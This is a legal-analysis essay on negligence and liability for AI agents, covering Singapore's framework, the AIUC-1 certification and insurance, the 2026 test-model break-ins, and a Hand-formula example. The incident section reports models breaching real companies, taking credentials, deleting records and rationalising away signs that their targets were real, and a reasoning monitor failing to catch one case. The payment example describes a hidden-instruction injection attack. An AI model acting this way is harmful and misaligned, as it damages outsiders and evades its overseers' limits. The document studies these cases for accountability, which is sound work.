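Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI on 22 January 2026. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, the government agency responsible for digital industries, wrote it for organisations that deploy agents. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) summarises the framework's four recommendations, which are to assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls and processes in place, and enable users to act responsibly.

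The framework is voluntary, but Chan, in the law firm Bird & Bird's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, says that organisations "remain legally accountable" for what their agents do. The ministry's own announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes the framework in more general terms, as emphasising that humans are "ultimately accountable".

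Neither statement creates a new legal claim, because a voluntary framework cannot make anyone liable. Chan's point is best understood as a warning that, under existing law, a company cannot avoid responsibility by blaming the agent or by pointing out that the framework was voluntary.

Singapore's framework suits ordinary businesses better than the October practices do, because it addresses deployers directly. It also comes from a government agency with no agent security product to sell. An expert could present it to an American court as evidence that the risks were known and that precautions existed. It would be weak evidence of American custom unless the expert could show that US companies follow it.

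### How the texts compare as evidence

Earlier frameworks were most useful in legal disputes when they contained specific rules, many firms followed them, their authors were reasonably neutral, and someone had audited the defendant against them. None of the new texts is strong on all four points.

| Text | Specific rules | Adoption | Neutral author | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP agent list | Medium: some measures have clear tests, others need judgement | Low to medium: specialists refer to it, but ordinary firms' practice is unclear | Medium: a non-profit, with many suppliers involved | Medium: private tests exist, and OWASP has announced certification |
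| NIST initiative and concept paper | Low: mostly plans and questions | Too early to score | High: a government agency | None |
| October practices | Medium for developers, lower for deployers | Too early to score | High: three government agencies | Low to medium: outside auditors recommended, but no certificate |
| Singapore's framework | Low to medium: broad aims, with recommended measures under them | Unclear | High: a government agency | None required |

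The government texts are largely neutral, but the vaguer ones are open to Choi's objection to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. OWASP's list contains some rules that an investigator can check, but a defendant has more reason to question the neutrality of the people who wrote it.

Adoption is the most important score for a plaintiff trying to prove custom, and the one most likely to change. If large customers start to require agent suppliers to adopt OWASP's measures, as the card networks did with PCI DSS, the list could become evidence of custom without any change to its text. Until then, a plaintiff can use it mainly to prove that the danger was known.

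### Predictions and likely first uses

Commentators already expect records kept under the new guidance to reach court. Hoefer (2026) argues in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that incident reports could help courts distinguish foreseeable failures from new ones and help insurers learn which controls reduce risk. Hoefer also warns that a candid report may state what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. That information could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

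This prediction is more convincing than a claim that the October practices will themselves become the standard of care. A report written under the October practices could contain the same kind of admission as TJX's audit reports. To avoid creating such evidence, some companies may write less candid reports or involve lawyers earlier. A company that kept no records, however, would struggle to prove that it had taken care.

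Forecasts about whole frameworks deserve more caution, because the leading cases did not test the 2014 predictions about the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. A complaint that cited the OWASP agent list would show only that a plaintiff's lawyer found the list useful.

The FTC has already cited OWASP's web list, and it may be able to use the agent list sooner than a private plaintiff could, because it does not need to prove that competitors follow the list. A company whose agent obeys a hidden instruction can no longer count on the leniency that Dollar Tree received after a new kind of attack, because the widely publicised agent list has ranked that risk first since December 2025.

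Reporting is the part of the October practices most likely to become compulsory soon. Hoefer reports that in October the White House's AI task force told developers they must disclose incidents immediately, and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. If that process uses the agencies' definitions, whether a developer has to report an event could depend on whether the agent's action was instructed. A company that misclassified an event might then face questions about the accuracy of its report as well as the security of its agent.

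## AIUC-1: an agent standard tied to audits, contracts and insurance

AIUC-1 is a voluntary standard for AI agents, written by a start-up that also arranges insurance for them. Its requirements correspond to many of the dangers on the OWASP agent list, but companies have stronger commercial reasons to adopt AIUC-1 than to follow the list. A business customer can refuse to buy an agent that lacks the certificate, and a vendor that holds one can buy insurance for harm its agents cause.

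### The company and its requirements

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. According to Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, its three founders were Rune Kvist, an early employee of the AI developer Anthropic; Brandon Wang, who had founded a consumer underwriting business; and Rajiv Dattani, who had worked on insurance at McKinsey and helped run METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. By September 2026 the company had raised at least $40 million, according to Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*.

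AIUC-1 had 51 requirements in August 2026, as Stan (2026), in *Lovable's answer to enterprise AI risk is an insurance policy from Lloyd's*, reported. They fall into six domains, which Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide from a company that sells AI security testing, describes in terms of what can go wrong:

| Domain | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | An attacker tricks the agent into revealing data it can reach |
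| Security | An attacker takes over an outside server that supplies the agent's tools |
| Safety | The agent takes an action that causes financial or physical harm |
| Reliability | The agent invents a fact and a business process relies on it |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish which agent acted or who gave it permission |
| Society | The agent's decisions are biased against a group of people |

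AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The January 2026 revision changed dozens of requirements and added a large group of new ones for voice agents. Frequent revision suits a technology that changes quickly, but if an attack leads to a lawsuit, the version in force on the day of the attack could be several revisions newer than the one the auditor used.

### How a company earns the certificate

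Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, tells prospective clients that AIUC first works with a company to fix gaps in its policies, practices and technical controls. AIUC then runs prompt injections and other tests on the company's working system, looking for leaked data, unsafe use of tools and invented answers. An audit firm examines the evidence and decides whether the company meets the standard. AIUC issues the certificate, which lasts a year, and repeats the technical tests each quarter.

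AIUC's testing draws on more than 5,000 attack scenarios. CFO Dive reported that the accounting firm KPMG put one of its agent products through more than 900 tests, which found no critical or major vulnerabilities. But Mindgard cautions that many scenarios are variations on the same attack, and that their value depends on whether they suit the particular agent. Tests designed for a customer service voice agent would reveal little about an agent that writes and runs code.

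Much of the standard does not depend on such tests. Aguardic, which sells compliance software, counts six requirements that call for quarterly testing by outsiders: one on security, three on safety and two on reliability. For others, a company must provide documents, such as terms of service that explain how it handles data. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that paperwork alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and society, where compliance is a matter of judgement.

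According to Mindgard, AIUC has not published what happens when a certified company fails a quarterly test. If a company fails in March and keeps its certificate until December, a customer who relies on the certificate in June may be misled. Visa faced a similar problem when hackers broke into card processors it had listed as compliant.

### SOC 2, the report that buyers came to expect

Kvist has compared AIUC-1 to SOC 2, an audit report on how a service company protects its customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, and independent accountants carry out the examination. A Type 1 report assesses the company's controls at a single point in time. Buyers generally prefer a Type 2 report because it also tests whether the controls worked over a period,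 usually several months.

No general law requires a software company to have a SOC 2 report. Buyers ask for one because they cannot inspect every supplier, and suppliers agree because a single report can satisfy many buyers. A purchasing department may reject a start-up that has no report, even if its product is good. The buyer can also require the report in the contract, so a supplier that lets it lapse is in breach. PCI DSS spread through contracts too, but the card networks imposed it on everyone, whereas SOC 2 spread through many separate purchasing decisions.

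Zeltser points out that SOC 2 does not cover risks specific to agents, such as prompt injection. AIUC-1 keeps the parts of SOC 2 that buyers already understand (an outside audit and a result they can ask for by name) and adds tests of the agent itself.

AIUC-1 also shares a weakness with SOC 2, where the supplier chooses and pays its auditor and audit firms compete for repeat business. Zeltser writes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of SOC reports, and sees the same danger for AIUC-1.

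### Adoption in 2026

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to obtain the certificate and the insurance. Its policy covers what its voice agents do when its customers use them, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. In a February 2026 interview, Kvist said the cover includes data leaks and financial losses from invented answers, according to the summary in TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026).

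On 30 June the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that runs a public register of cloud and AI providers' security, announced that companies on the register could display an AIUC-1 mark. The Alliance had contributed to the standard, so its support is not independent. Lovable, whose product lets people build software by describing it, announced its certificate in August, and Stan reported that the company was trying to win over corporate purchasing departments. KPMG followed later that month, and CFO Dive listed the coding company Cursor as certified too. The accounting software company BlackLine announced its certification on 18 November (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

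These companies mostly sell agents or build them into products, so their certificates are weak evidence of what a careful retailer or hospital does when it runs an agent. UiPath, which makes automation software, gave technical advice on the standard, as did Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase. Mindgard describes Cisco and JPMorgan as early adopters as well as contributors, but advising on a standard does not mean that a company's own agents meet it.

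The most important development for future adoption came in October, when the AICPA announced a joint certification with AIUC (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 19 October 2026). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (theprofessions.cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The Journal of Accountancy describes it as a pilot, with a full launch expected in early 2027. If the pilot succeeds, accountants who already sell SOC 2 reports will be able to offer clients an agent certificate as well, and buyers who already require SOC 2 can easily require AIUC-1 too. A plaintiff trying to prove industry custom in 2028 might then be able to cite far more than a handful of certificates.

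### How insurers enforce security measures

Insurers have helped turn private standards into law before. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of fire safety. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. Its model codes are not binding until a state or local government adopts them. Governments usually do, partly because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces its codes and set premiums accordingly. The association also publishes the National Electrical Code, which the North Carolina court treated as law in *Lutz Industries*.

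Insurers began selling narrow cyber insurance policies in the late 1990s, and in the 2010s their application forms became a common security checklist for businesses. Applicants had to say whether they kept backups, trained their staff and used particular protections. Insurers used the answers to help set prices and exclusions.

*Travelers v. International Control Services* (2022) shows how an insurer can contest cover over a false answer in an application. International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, applied to Travelers for a cyber policy. Its chief executive signed a statement that the company used multi-factor authentication for remote access and for administrators' accounts. In May 2022 criminals attacked the company with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. Travelers investigated and concluded that the company used multi-factor authentication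 only on its firewall, not on its servers.

Besides refusing the claim, Travelers asked a federal court in July to rescind the policy, which means treating it as though it had never existed. The policyholder agreed within two months, so the judge never decided whether the statement was false or how much it mattered. The case therefore sets no precedent, but it shows that a single answer can cause a company to lose its whole policy. Under Illinois law, an insurer can rescind if a false statement materially affected its decision to take on the risk. Unlike a negligence plaintiff, the insurer does not have to prove that the missing protection would have stopped the attack.

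The same could happen with agents. CSIS reports that underwriters at Beazley, a London insurer, now ask structured questions about AI governance before they offer cover. Suppose a company answers that a person approves every payment its agent makes, and its staff later switch that step off to save time. Whether the insurer could rescind the policy would depend on its terms and on what was true when the company applied. But a customer who sued the company might obtain its signed answers, which describe a precaution it considered workable.

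Insurance may still be a poor way to improve security. CSIS describes a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage, seldom enforced their security requirements consistently, and may have helped finance ransomware by reimbursing ransoms. CSIS accepts this history but blames it on a lack of shared incident data and reliable ways to check customers' security. Travelers, for example, discovered what its customer actually did only after the attack.

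### General policies begin to exclude AI

For now, many businesses probably have some insurance cover for AI without having asked for it, because their policies predate the widespread use of generative AI and do not mention it. Insurers call this silent cover. In July 2026, AIUC, writing with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated that silent cover made up more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to agents. AIUC has a commercial interest in this estimate because it sells insurance that explicitly covers AI.

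Insurers have started to remove this cover. Many insurers in the United States use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk. Its optional exclusion for generative AI took effect on 1 January 2026. Insurers can add it to commercial general liability policies, which cover a business against claims by outsiders for injury and damage. More than 60 insurers applied to use AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had reportedly approved more than 80 per cent of such requests by April. In July the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for agents.

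Insurers may obtain approval for an exclusion without adding it to their policies. AIG, for example, received permission for one but stated that it had no current plans to use it. The wording of exclusions also varies. W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a plaintiff who merely alleged that an agent caused the harm could accidentally remove the defendant's cover, and with it the money to pay a judgment. Plaintiffs' lawyers would therefore have a reason to describe the same event as a failure by the company's staff.

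Purely financial losses are particularly hard to insure. In October 2025, the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, compared 14 kinds of AI risk with eight common types of business policy and marked 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Claims for injury and physical damage were among the few still covered under general liability and product policies, though the new exclusions could remove some of those too. If an agent sends funds to a fraudster, the business would usually need a separate crime policy to cover the loss, and most businesses do not have one. The economic loss doctrine often prevents the victim of such a loss from suing for negligence, so the victim may get no help from either insurance or tort law.

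Developers of the underlying models bear little of this risk. OpenAI's standard terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports that other developers offer comparable terms. A business that deploys an agent may therefore find that its insurer excludes the loss and the model developer owes at most a year's fees.

### From certificate to insurance policy

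These exclusions create a market for AIUC. Insurers cannot easily price an agent's risk because they do not know which tools the agent has, how the company supervises it or whether the promised controls exist. AIUC-1 is meant to provide that information. Kvist told Goldman that passing the audit could qualify an agent for better terms, as having airbags does for a car.

Certification does not always include insurance. Mindgard describes the policy as a separate product that a company may buy once it is certified. But Stan reported that Lovable's customers who use the certified agent are covered through Lloyd's, the London insurance market. CSIS puts AIUC's maximum cover at $50 million for each insured company. That is generous for a small software firm, but it would cover little of the losses if one faulty agent harmed hundreds of customers at once.

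Insurance could spread AIUC-1 even if few buyers care about its details. Businesses routinely require suppliers to prove they are insured. If general policies exclude agents, a buyer that requires insurance will in effect require whatever standard the specialist insurers use. That standard may not be AIUC-1, because Armilla and Munich Re also sell cover for AI failures and neither has to adopt it.

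### One company in several roles

Zeltser's main criticism is that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. Zack Korman, a security researcher whom both Zeltser and Mindgard cite, argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every stage. According to Schellman's description of the process, AIUC also helps companies fix their weaknesses before testing them, so it may not be the best judge of whether the controls it helped to design are effective.

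An outside audit firm only partly limits these conflicts, because AIUC accredits the firm and runs the attacks on the agent, while the firm examines documents and other evidence. By contrast, accredited certification bodies issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and the AICPA governs SOC 2 but does not sell insurance against the failures its members look for.

The vendor has a good deal of control too. It chooses the auditor and, because the standard does not define "AI agent", also decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. A vendor could certify a cautious version that answers questions and sell customers another that issues refunds. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, model versions, tools and data the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results.

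Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated their debt and the ratings were often too generous. Kvist used a similar comparison in AIUC's favour, arguing in an interview reported by The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025) that nobody would rely on a bank to rate its own bonds. That is a good argument for an outside assessor, but the rating agencies were outside assessors too, and they still had a reason to please their clients.

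The founders reply that insurance gives AIUC a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC itself, whereas rating agencies did not have to compensate investors when bonds failed. The principle also has support from people with no commercial stake in it. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that letting developers pick their own safety auditors creates a conflict of interest. It proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own capital on their assessments.

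How far this answers the criticism depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard, citing media reports, writes that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs the policies, sets the price and earns commission, while a partner insurer, with Beazley named as one, pays the claims. AIUC may earn additional commission if claims are low. On this account, a large claim would reduce AIUC's future income and might damage its partner's trust, but the partner would lose the capital. AIUC therefore has a real incentive to certify carefully, though a weaker one than its founders suggest in their reply. As a young company trying to set the industry benchmark, it also gains from issuing many certificates quickly, while serious claims may take years to arrive.

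The partner insurer has the strongest reason to check AIUC's work, and could demand stricter tests or withdraw. But cyber insurers had the same reason to check their customers' security, and Schwarcz and Wolff found that they mostly did not do it well.

### What a court would make of a certificate

A vendor sued after an attack would offer its certificate as evidence of reasonable care, which a jury could weigh but would not have to accept. No court appears to have ruled on an AIUC-1 certificate, so what follows is a prediction based on how courts have treated similar evidence.

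The parties would probably argue first about what the certificate covered. It would prove little if the attack came through a tool the vendor added after the audit, but it would be more persuasive if the attack came through the certified agent by a method AIUC had tested, particularly with a recent quarterly test result.

The plaintiff would then question AIUC's independence. This is unlikely to keep the certificate out of evidence, since courts usually let the jury weigh a witness's financial interest, but it could seriously damage the certificate's credibility. The plaintiff's lawyer could ask who chose the agent for testing, who helped repair it, who tested it and who earned commission on the policy. A vendor could answer by pointing to detailed test records, but if it had only the certificate, it would have to rely on AIUC's reputation, which is new.

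State law may give the vendor little extra help for now. California's SB 813 would support the certificate only if the state identifies AIUC-1 as a standard, and Ohio's safe harbour for data breaches does not list it.

A business that only bought the agent could instead use the certificate to argue that it chose its supplier carefully. That would be a reasonable answer to a claim that the business should never have trusted the product, but not to a claim that it gave the agent access to far more data than the agent's job required.

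The records behind the certificate may help plaintiffs more than the certificate helps defendants. AIUC's review identifies gaps before the audit, and its quarterly tests show which attacks succeeded. A plaintiff could use these records as the banks' expert used TJX's audit reports. The insurance would be much less useful to the plaintiff, because federal evidence rules do not allow anyone to prove carelessness by showing that a defendant had, or lacked, liability insurance.

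AIUC and its auditors could also become defendants. A buyer that made its contract conditional on the certificate would resemble the bank that sued Savvis. Someone who merely saw the mark on the Cloud Security Alliance's public register would have a much weaker claim. A buyer that wants to rely on the audit should therefore ask for the report itself and get the auditor to agree in writing that the buyer may rely on it.

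## The 2026 agent break-ins: how a negligence claim would be argued

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that AI models under test had broken into real organisations' computer systems. The tests measured how well the models could attack computers, and the same outside company, Irregular, had supplied or run them. The organisations had not agreed to take part and had no contract that would help them recover their losses, so they would ordinarily turn to negligence law. No court has yet decided such a claim.

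### What the developers disclosed

Anthropic began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found break-ins at three organisations. Claude, Anthropic's model, had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular.

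The most serious of these incidents affected a company that happened to share a name with the fictional target of an exercise. Claude took login credentials from the company and reached a database of live records. Anthropic tried to contact all three organisations on 27 July, and neither of the two it reached had noticed anything.

In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, and revised its explanation of the others. It had first described them as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, but after a longer investigation it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. It also disclosed that in the incident involving the shared name, Claude had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate independently.

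Meta disclosed its incident on 6 August. AJC's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" during Irregular's testing and did not name the affected company. Meta promised a full account after its investigation, according to Fortune (2026). A source familiar with the incident told CNN (2026) that testing standards had to rise "significantly".

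In May, Google's model Gemini entered three companies' systems (The Straits Times, *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026). The incidents became public only on 18 September. Heather Adkins, a Google security executive, said the model stopped each time it realised it had reached a real company, and that Google had made sure the companies knew. Irregular said the cause was the same as at the other developers and that it had since fixed the known problems.

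### Who has sued

No lawsuit against Anthropic, Meta or Google over these incidents has been widely reported. The two prominent lawsuits are both against OpenAI, and neither plaintiff is a company whose systems an agent entered.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group, sued OpenAI in a California state court on 29 September over the Hugging Face break-in. Its central argument is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court order against further break-ins (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the case meritless.

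LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which covers people who "knowingly" enter a system without permission. It alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Such knowledge would be hard to allege against a developer that believed its test had no internet connection. The federal hacking law similarly requires intent. Legal experts quoted in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* therefore expect most civil claims over such incidents to depend on negligence.

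California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed the other lawsuit in November. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of developing advanced models without adequate monitoring and of obstructing the state's investigation. Bonta argues in the complaint that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. A private plaintiff would make much the same argument to establish duty and breach.

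Hugging Face has not sued, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to publish the records of what the agents did and to commit $100 million of computing power to cyber defence.

### Duty to a stranger

Suppose the company with the shared name sues Anthropic in California, where Anthropic is headquartered. The company would have to show that Anthropic owed a duty of care to a business it had never dealt with.

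The company could argue, as the plaintiffs did in *Target* and *Dittman*, that the defendant's own conduct put others at risk. Its argument would be simpler than theirs because the defendant's own software, not an outside criminal, entered the company's system while doing a task the defendant had set.

Foreseeability would be the main dispute. Anthropic could argue that it believed the test environment had no connection to the outside world. It also wrote in September that it had never tested a security exercise with mixed signals about whether the setting was real. But when California courts decide whether a duty exists, they ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events. The company bringing the claim could argue that harm to outsiders is an obvious danger of telling a capable model to break into computers with its usual safeguards switched off.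 Anthropic had also described milder forms of the same recklessness in the safety reports it publishes with its models.

Developers will find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen later incidents. Legal experts told the Independent Tribune that such break-ins will become easier to call foreseeable as they become more frequent. A developer whose test agent enters someone else's system in 2027 will have to explain why it did not act on the 2026 disclosures.

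A second company, a security firm, might have more trouble showing it was a foreseeable victim. In another of the July incidents, Claude put a harmful program on a public software library, and the firm's automatic scanner ran it. Claude did not know the firm existed. The firm would have to argue that the risk extended to anyone who used the library. It has a reasonable case, because people use such libraries to download what others put there.

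### Breach

Anthropic's own account contains much of the evidence a plaintiff would need to prove breach. In July Anthropic wrote that several measures on its side and Irregular's "could have prevented these incidents", or at least made them less likely. These included checking every route to the internet before a test, watching the logs during it, and reviewing the records more thoroughly afterwards. Under the Hand formula, checking whether a supposedly isolated machine can reach the internet is a small burden compared with the harm a hacking agent could do.

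Outside experts have made similar criticisms. Writing for the digital rights group EFF, McKinney and Python (2026) argue in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* that AI developers neglected long-established security practices that would probably have prevented the break-ins. They add that poor monitoring delayed the discovery of most of them. Experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) traced the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents to preventable weaknesses in the test environments.

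Anthropic might answer that it did what others in the industry did. Several leading developers had the same problem with the same supplier, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has said it allowed internet access in its own tests as a standard practice. Neither fact helps Anthropic much. The Institute opened its connection on purpose, whereas Anthropic intended to have no connection and did not confirm that there was none. And if every developer relied on the supplier without checking, a court could treat this as the kind of common failing that Hand refused to excuse in the tugs case.

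Anthropic could also blame Irregular. In American law, a client is generally not liable for an independent contractor's negligence, with an exception for unusually dangerous work. The plaintiff would respond by focusing on Anthropic's own failures, such as not monitoring its model, and would probably sue Irregular as well.

### Whether a later framework counts

The October practices from NIST and its partner agencies fit this case better than any other framework because they are mainly for developers and testers. But they appeared after all these incidents, and a jury has to judge Anthropic by what a careful developer would have done at the time. The practices therefore cannot set the standard for a test that took place months earlier.

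The recommendations could still have a limited use. Many of them refer to the 2024 version of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, so an expert could testify that the agencies were applying established security principles to agents, and cite the older framework for those principles. Anthropic would reply that the agencies published new guidance because the old guidance did not tell developers how to contain a capable agent.

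The OWASP agent list came out just before the earliest of the four Anthropic incidents, so it could help show that the danger was known. But its title refers to "agentic applications", and Anthropic could object that OWASP wrote it for companies deploying agents, not for laboratories measuring how well a model can attack.

Under rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, and a similar California rule, a plaintiff cannot use improvements that a defendant made after an accident to prove that the defendant had been careless. The rule exists so that companies do not put off repairs for fear of creating evidence. It would cover the changes announced on 31 August in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which the plaintiff could mention only for another purpose, such as answering a claim that better monitoring was not feasible. The rule probably would not exclude the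 July admission about what could have prevented the incidents, because describing a failure is different from repairing it. It also does not normally cover guidance from an outside body such as NIST, though a judge could still exclude that guidance as irrelevant or misleading.

Timing would no longer be an issue for incidents after October 2026. A developer that followed the October practices could cite this as evidence of care, and a plaintiff could ask why a developer had not followed them. The practices may still be of limited help to victims. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the practices for leaving victims of such incidents exposed.

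### Causation

Causation may be easier to prove here than Och expects in most AI cases. In September Anthropic wrote that it believed the incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended. A plaintiff suing Anthropic could use that statement as strong evidence that the failure to isolate them caused the incidents.

The other missing measures require more careful proof, but a developer can return a model to an earlier point in the recorded incident, change one fact and see what happens, which is impossible after a human accident. Anthropic did this with the model that attacked the company with the shared name. When the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. A plaintiff could use this result to argue that clear instructions about permitted targets, which Claude never received, would probably have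 prevented the harm.

The same method can help a defendant. Anthropic repeated the experiment with the model that had uploaded the harmful program, and clearer signs that the setting was real made little difference until the evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic also found that one of its newer monitoring systems, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed that incident because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the setting as simulated. If the plaintiff argued only that Anthropic should have used such a monitor, the claim would fail on causation.

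Anthropic could also argue that the plaintiff's own weak security contributed to the harm. Under California's comparative fault rule, this would reduce the damages but not defeat the claim.

### AB 316 and blaming the agent

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred developers from arguing that a model made its own decision and so broke the chain of causation, as a human criminal's unforeseeable act sometimes can. The law, passed as AB 316 and now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, applies to any defendant that "developed, modified, or used" the AI and rules out the defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST cites it against OpenAI.

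AB 316 removes one defence without creating a new claim. The plaintiff must still prove duty, breach, causation and damage, and the defendant can still argue that it took reasonable care or could not have foreseen the harm. Defendants will try to present the forbidden defence, "the model did it, so we are not responsible", as an argument about foreseeability, "no careful developer would have predicted what the model did", and the two may be difficult to tell apart.

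The law covers anyone who used the AI, so it applies to an ordinary business that deploys an agent as well as to the developer, though they can still dispute which of them was at fault. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June a German court took a comparable view of AI output. The court held Google liable for its AI search summaries because they were an expression of the company's own business, and it rejected the argument that users could check the answers themselves.

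### Damage

The company's losses may be the hardest part of its claim. They are probably the costs of investigating the break-in, replacing credentials, warning users and restoring records. All of these except perhaps the last are purely financial. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover income lost because of a gas leak, since the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. Anthropic would argue that the same rule protects it.

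The deleted records therefore matter because, if deleting data counts as damage to property, the company can bring a negligence claim for the damage and the losses that followed from it. American courts have disagreed, mostly in insurance cases, about whether data is property that someone can physically damage. A victim whose data the agent copied but did not delete would have a weaker claim, even if the copying did more harm to its business.

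The amounts at stake may also be too small to justify a lawsuit. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, called the known data loss in the OpenAI incidents fairly benign, but observed that the next target might be more sensitive. For now, a victim and a developer would both have good reasons to settle privately.

### A false payment, with numbers

Most businesses will face a different kind of claim, over an agent they bought and deployed. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) treats liability for agents that make purchases as an open question. A hypothetical case shows how a court might approach that question.

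Suppose a purchasing service uses an agent to pay suppliers from its clients' bank accounts. A fraudster sends an invoice containing hidden instructions, and the agent pays the fraudster $2 million of one client's money. The OWASP agent list recommends human approval before high-impact actions, but the service had no such check. The client sues. Many states would bar a negligence claim for a purely financial loss unless the contract required the service to use reasonable care, so assume that this contract did and that it did not limit damages.

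A person to check large payments would have cost $60,000 a year, which is *B*. Suppose that without the check there was a 5 per cent chance each year of a successful fraud (*P*), and that the likely loss was $2 million (*L*). Then

*P* × *L* = 0.05 × $2,000,000 = $100,000.

The check costs less than the expected loss, so on these figures the service failed to take reasonable care. The result depends heavily on *P*. If the true chance of fraud is below 3 per cent ($60,000 divided by $2 million), the check costs more than the expected loss.

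This calculation assumes that the check would stop every fraud. A real check would miss some, and the OWASP list itself warns that people approve harmful actions when an agent presents them convincingly. The correct comparison is between the cost of the check and the part of the expected loss that it would remove:

| Yearly chance of fraud (*P*) | Saved if the check stops every fraud | Saved if it stops half | Share it must stop to save more than $60,000 |
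|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20,000 | $10,000 | Cannot do so |
| 3% | $60,000 | $30,000 | Cannot do so |
| 5% | $100,000 | $50,000 | More than 60% |
| 10% | $200,000 | $100,000 | More than 30% |

At 5 per cent, a check that stops only half of frauds is not worth its cost, and the service wins.

To prove causation, the client must also show that the check would more likely than not have stopped this fraud, which roughly means that it stops more than half of such frauds. At a 5 per cent risk, a check that stops 55 per cent of frauds would satisfy causation but not breach. At a 10 per cent risk, a check that stops 40 per cent would be worth buying, so leaving it out would be careless, but the client would probably still lose on causation.

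The client might do better to argue that the service should have taken a cheaper precaution. If the service had limited the agent to $200,000 in payments before a person had to review them, the expected loss at a 5 per cent risk would have been only $10,000 a year, so the $60,000 check would have been unnecessary. The limit itself might have caused little more than some delay. The OWASP principle of least agency supports this argument.

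### What to do when nobody knows P

The OWASP list contains no estimate of how often an attack will succeed against a particular purchasing agent, and new systems have too short a history to base one on.

A clean record from a few services is weak evidence that the risk is low. If 20 comparable services had used similar agents for a year without a fraud of this kind, the risk could still be far above the 3 per cent threshold, or far below it. Even if each service had a 14 per cent chance of a fraud each year, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none, because 0.86 to the power of 20 is about 0.05. About 100 services would need a clean year before an expert could rule out a 3 per cent risk with the same confidence. That calculation also assumes that attacks are independent and that fraudsters will not improve their methods, but they will.

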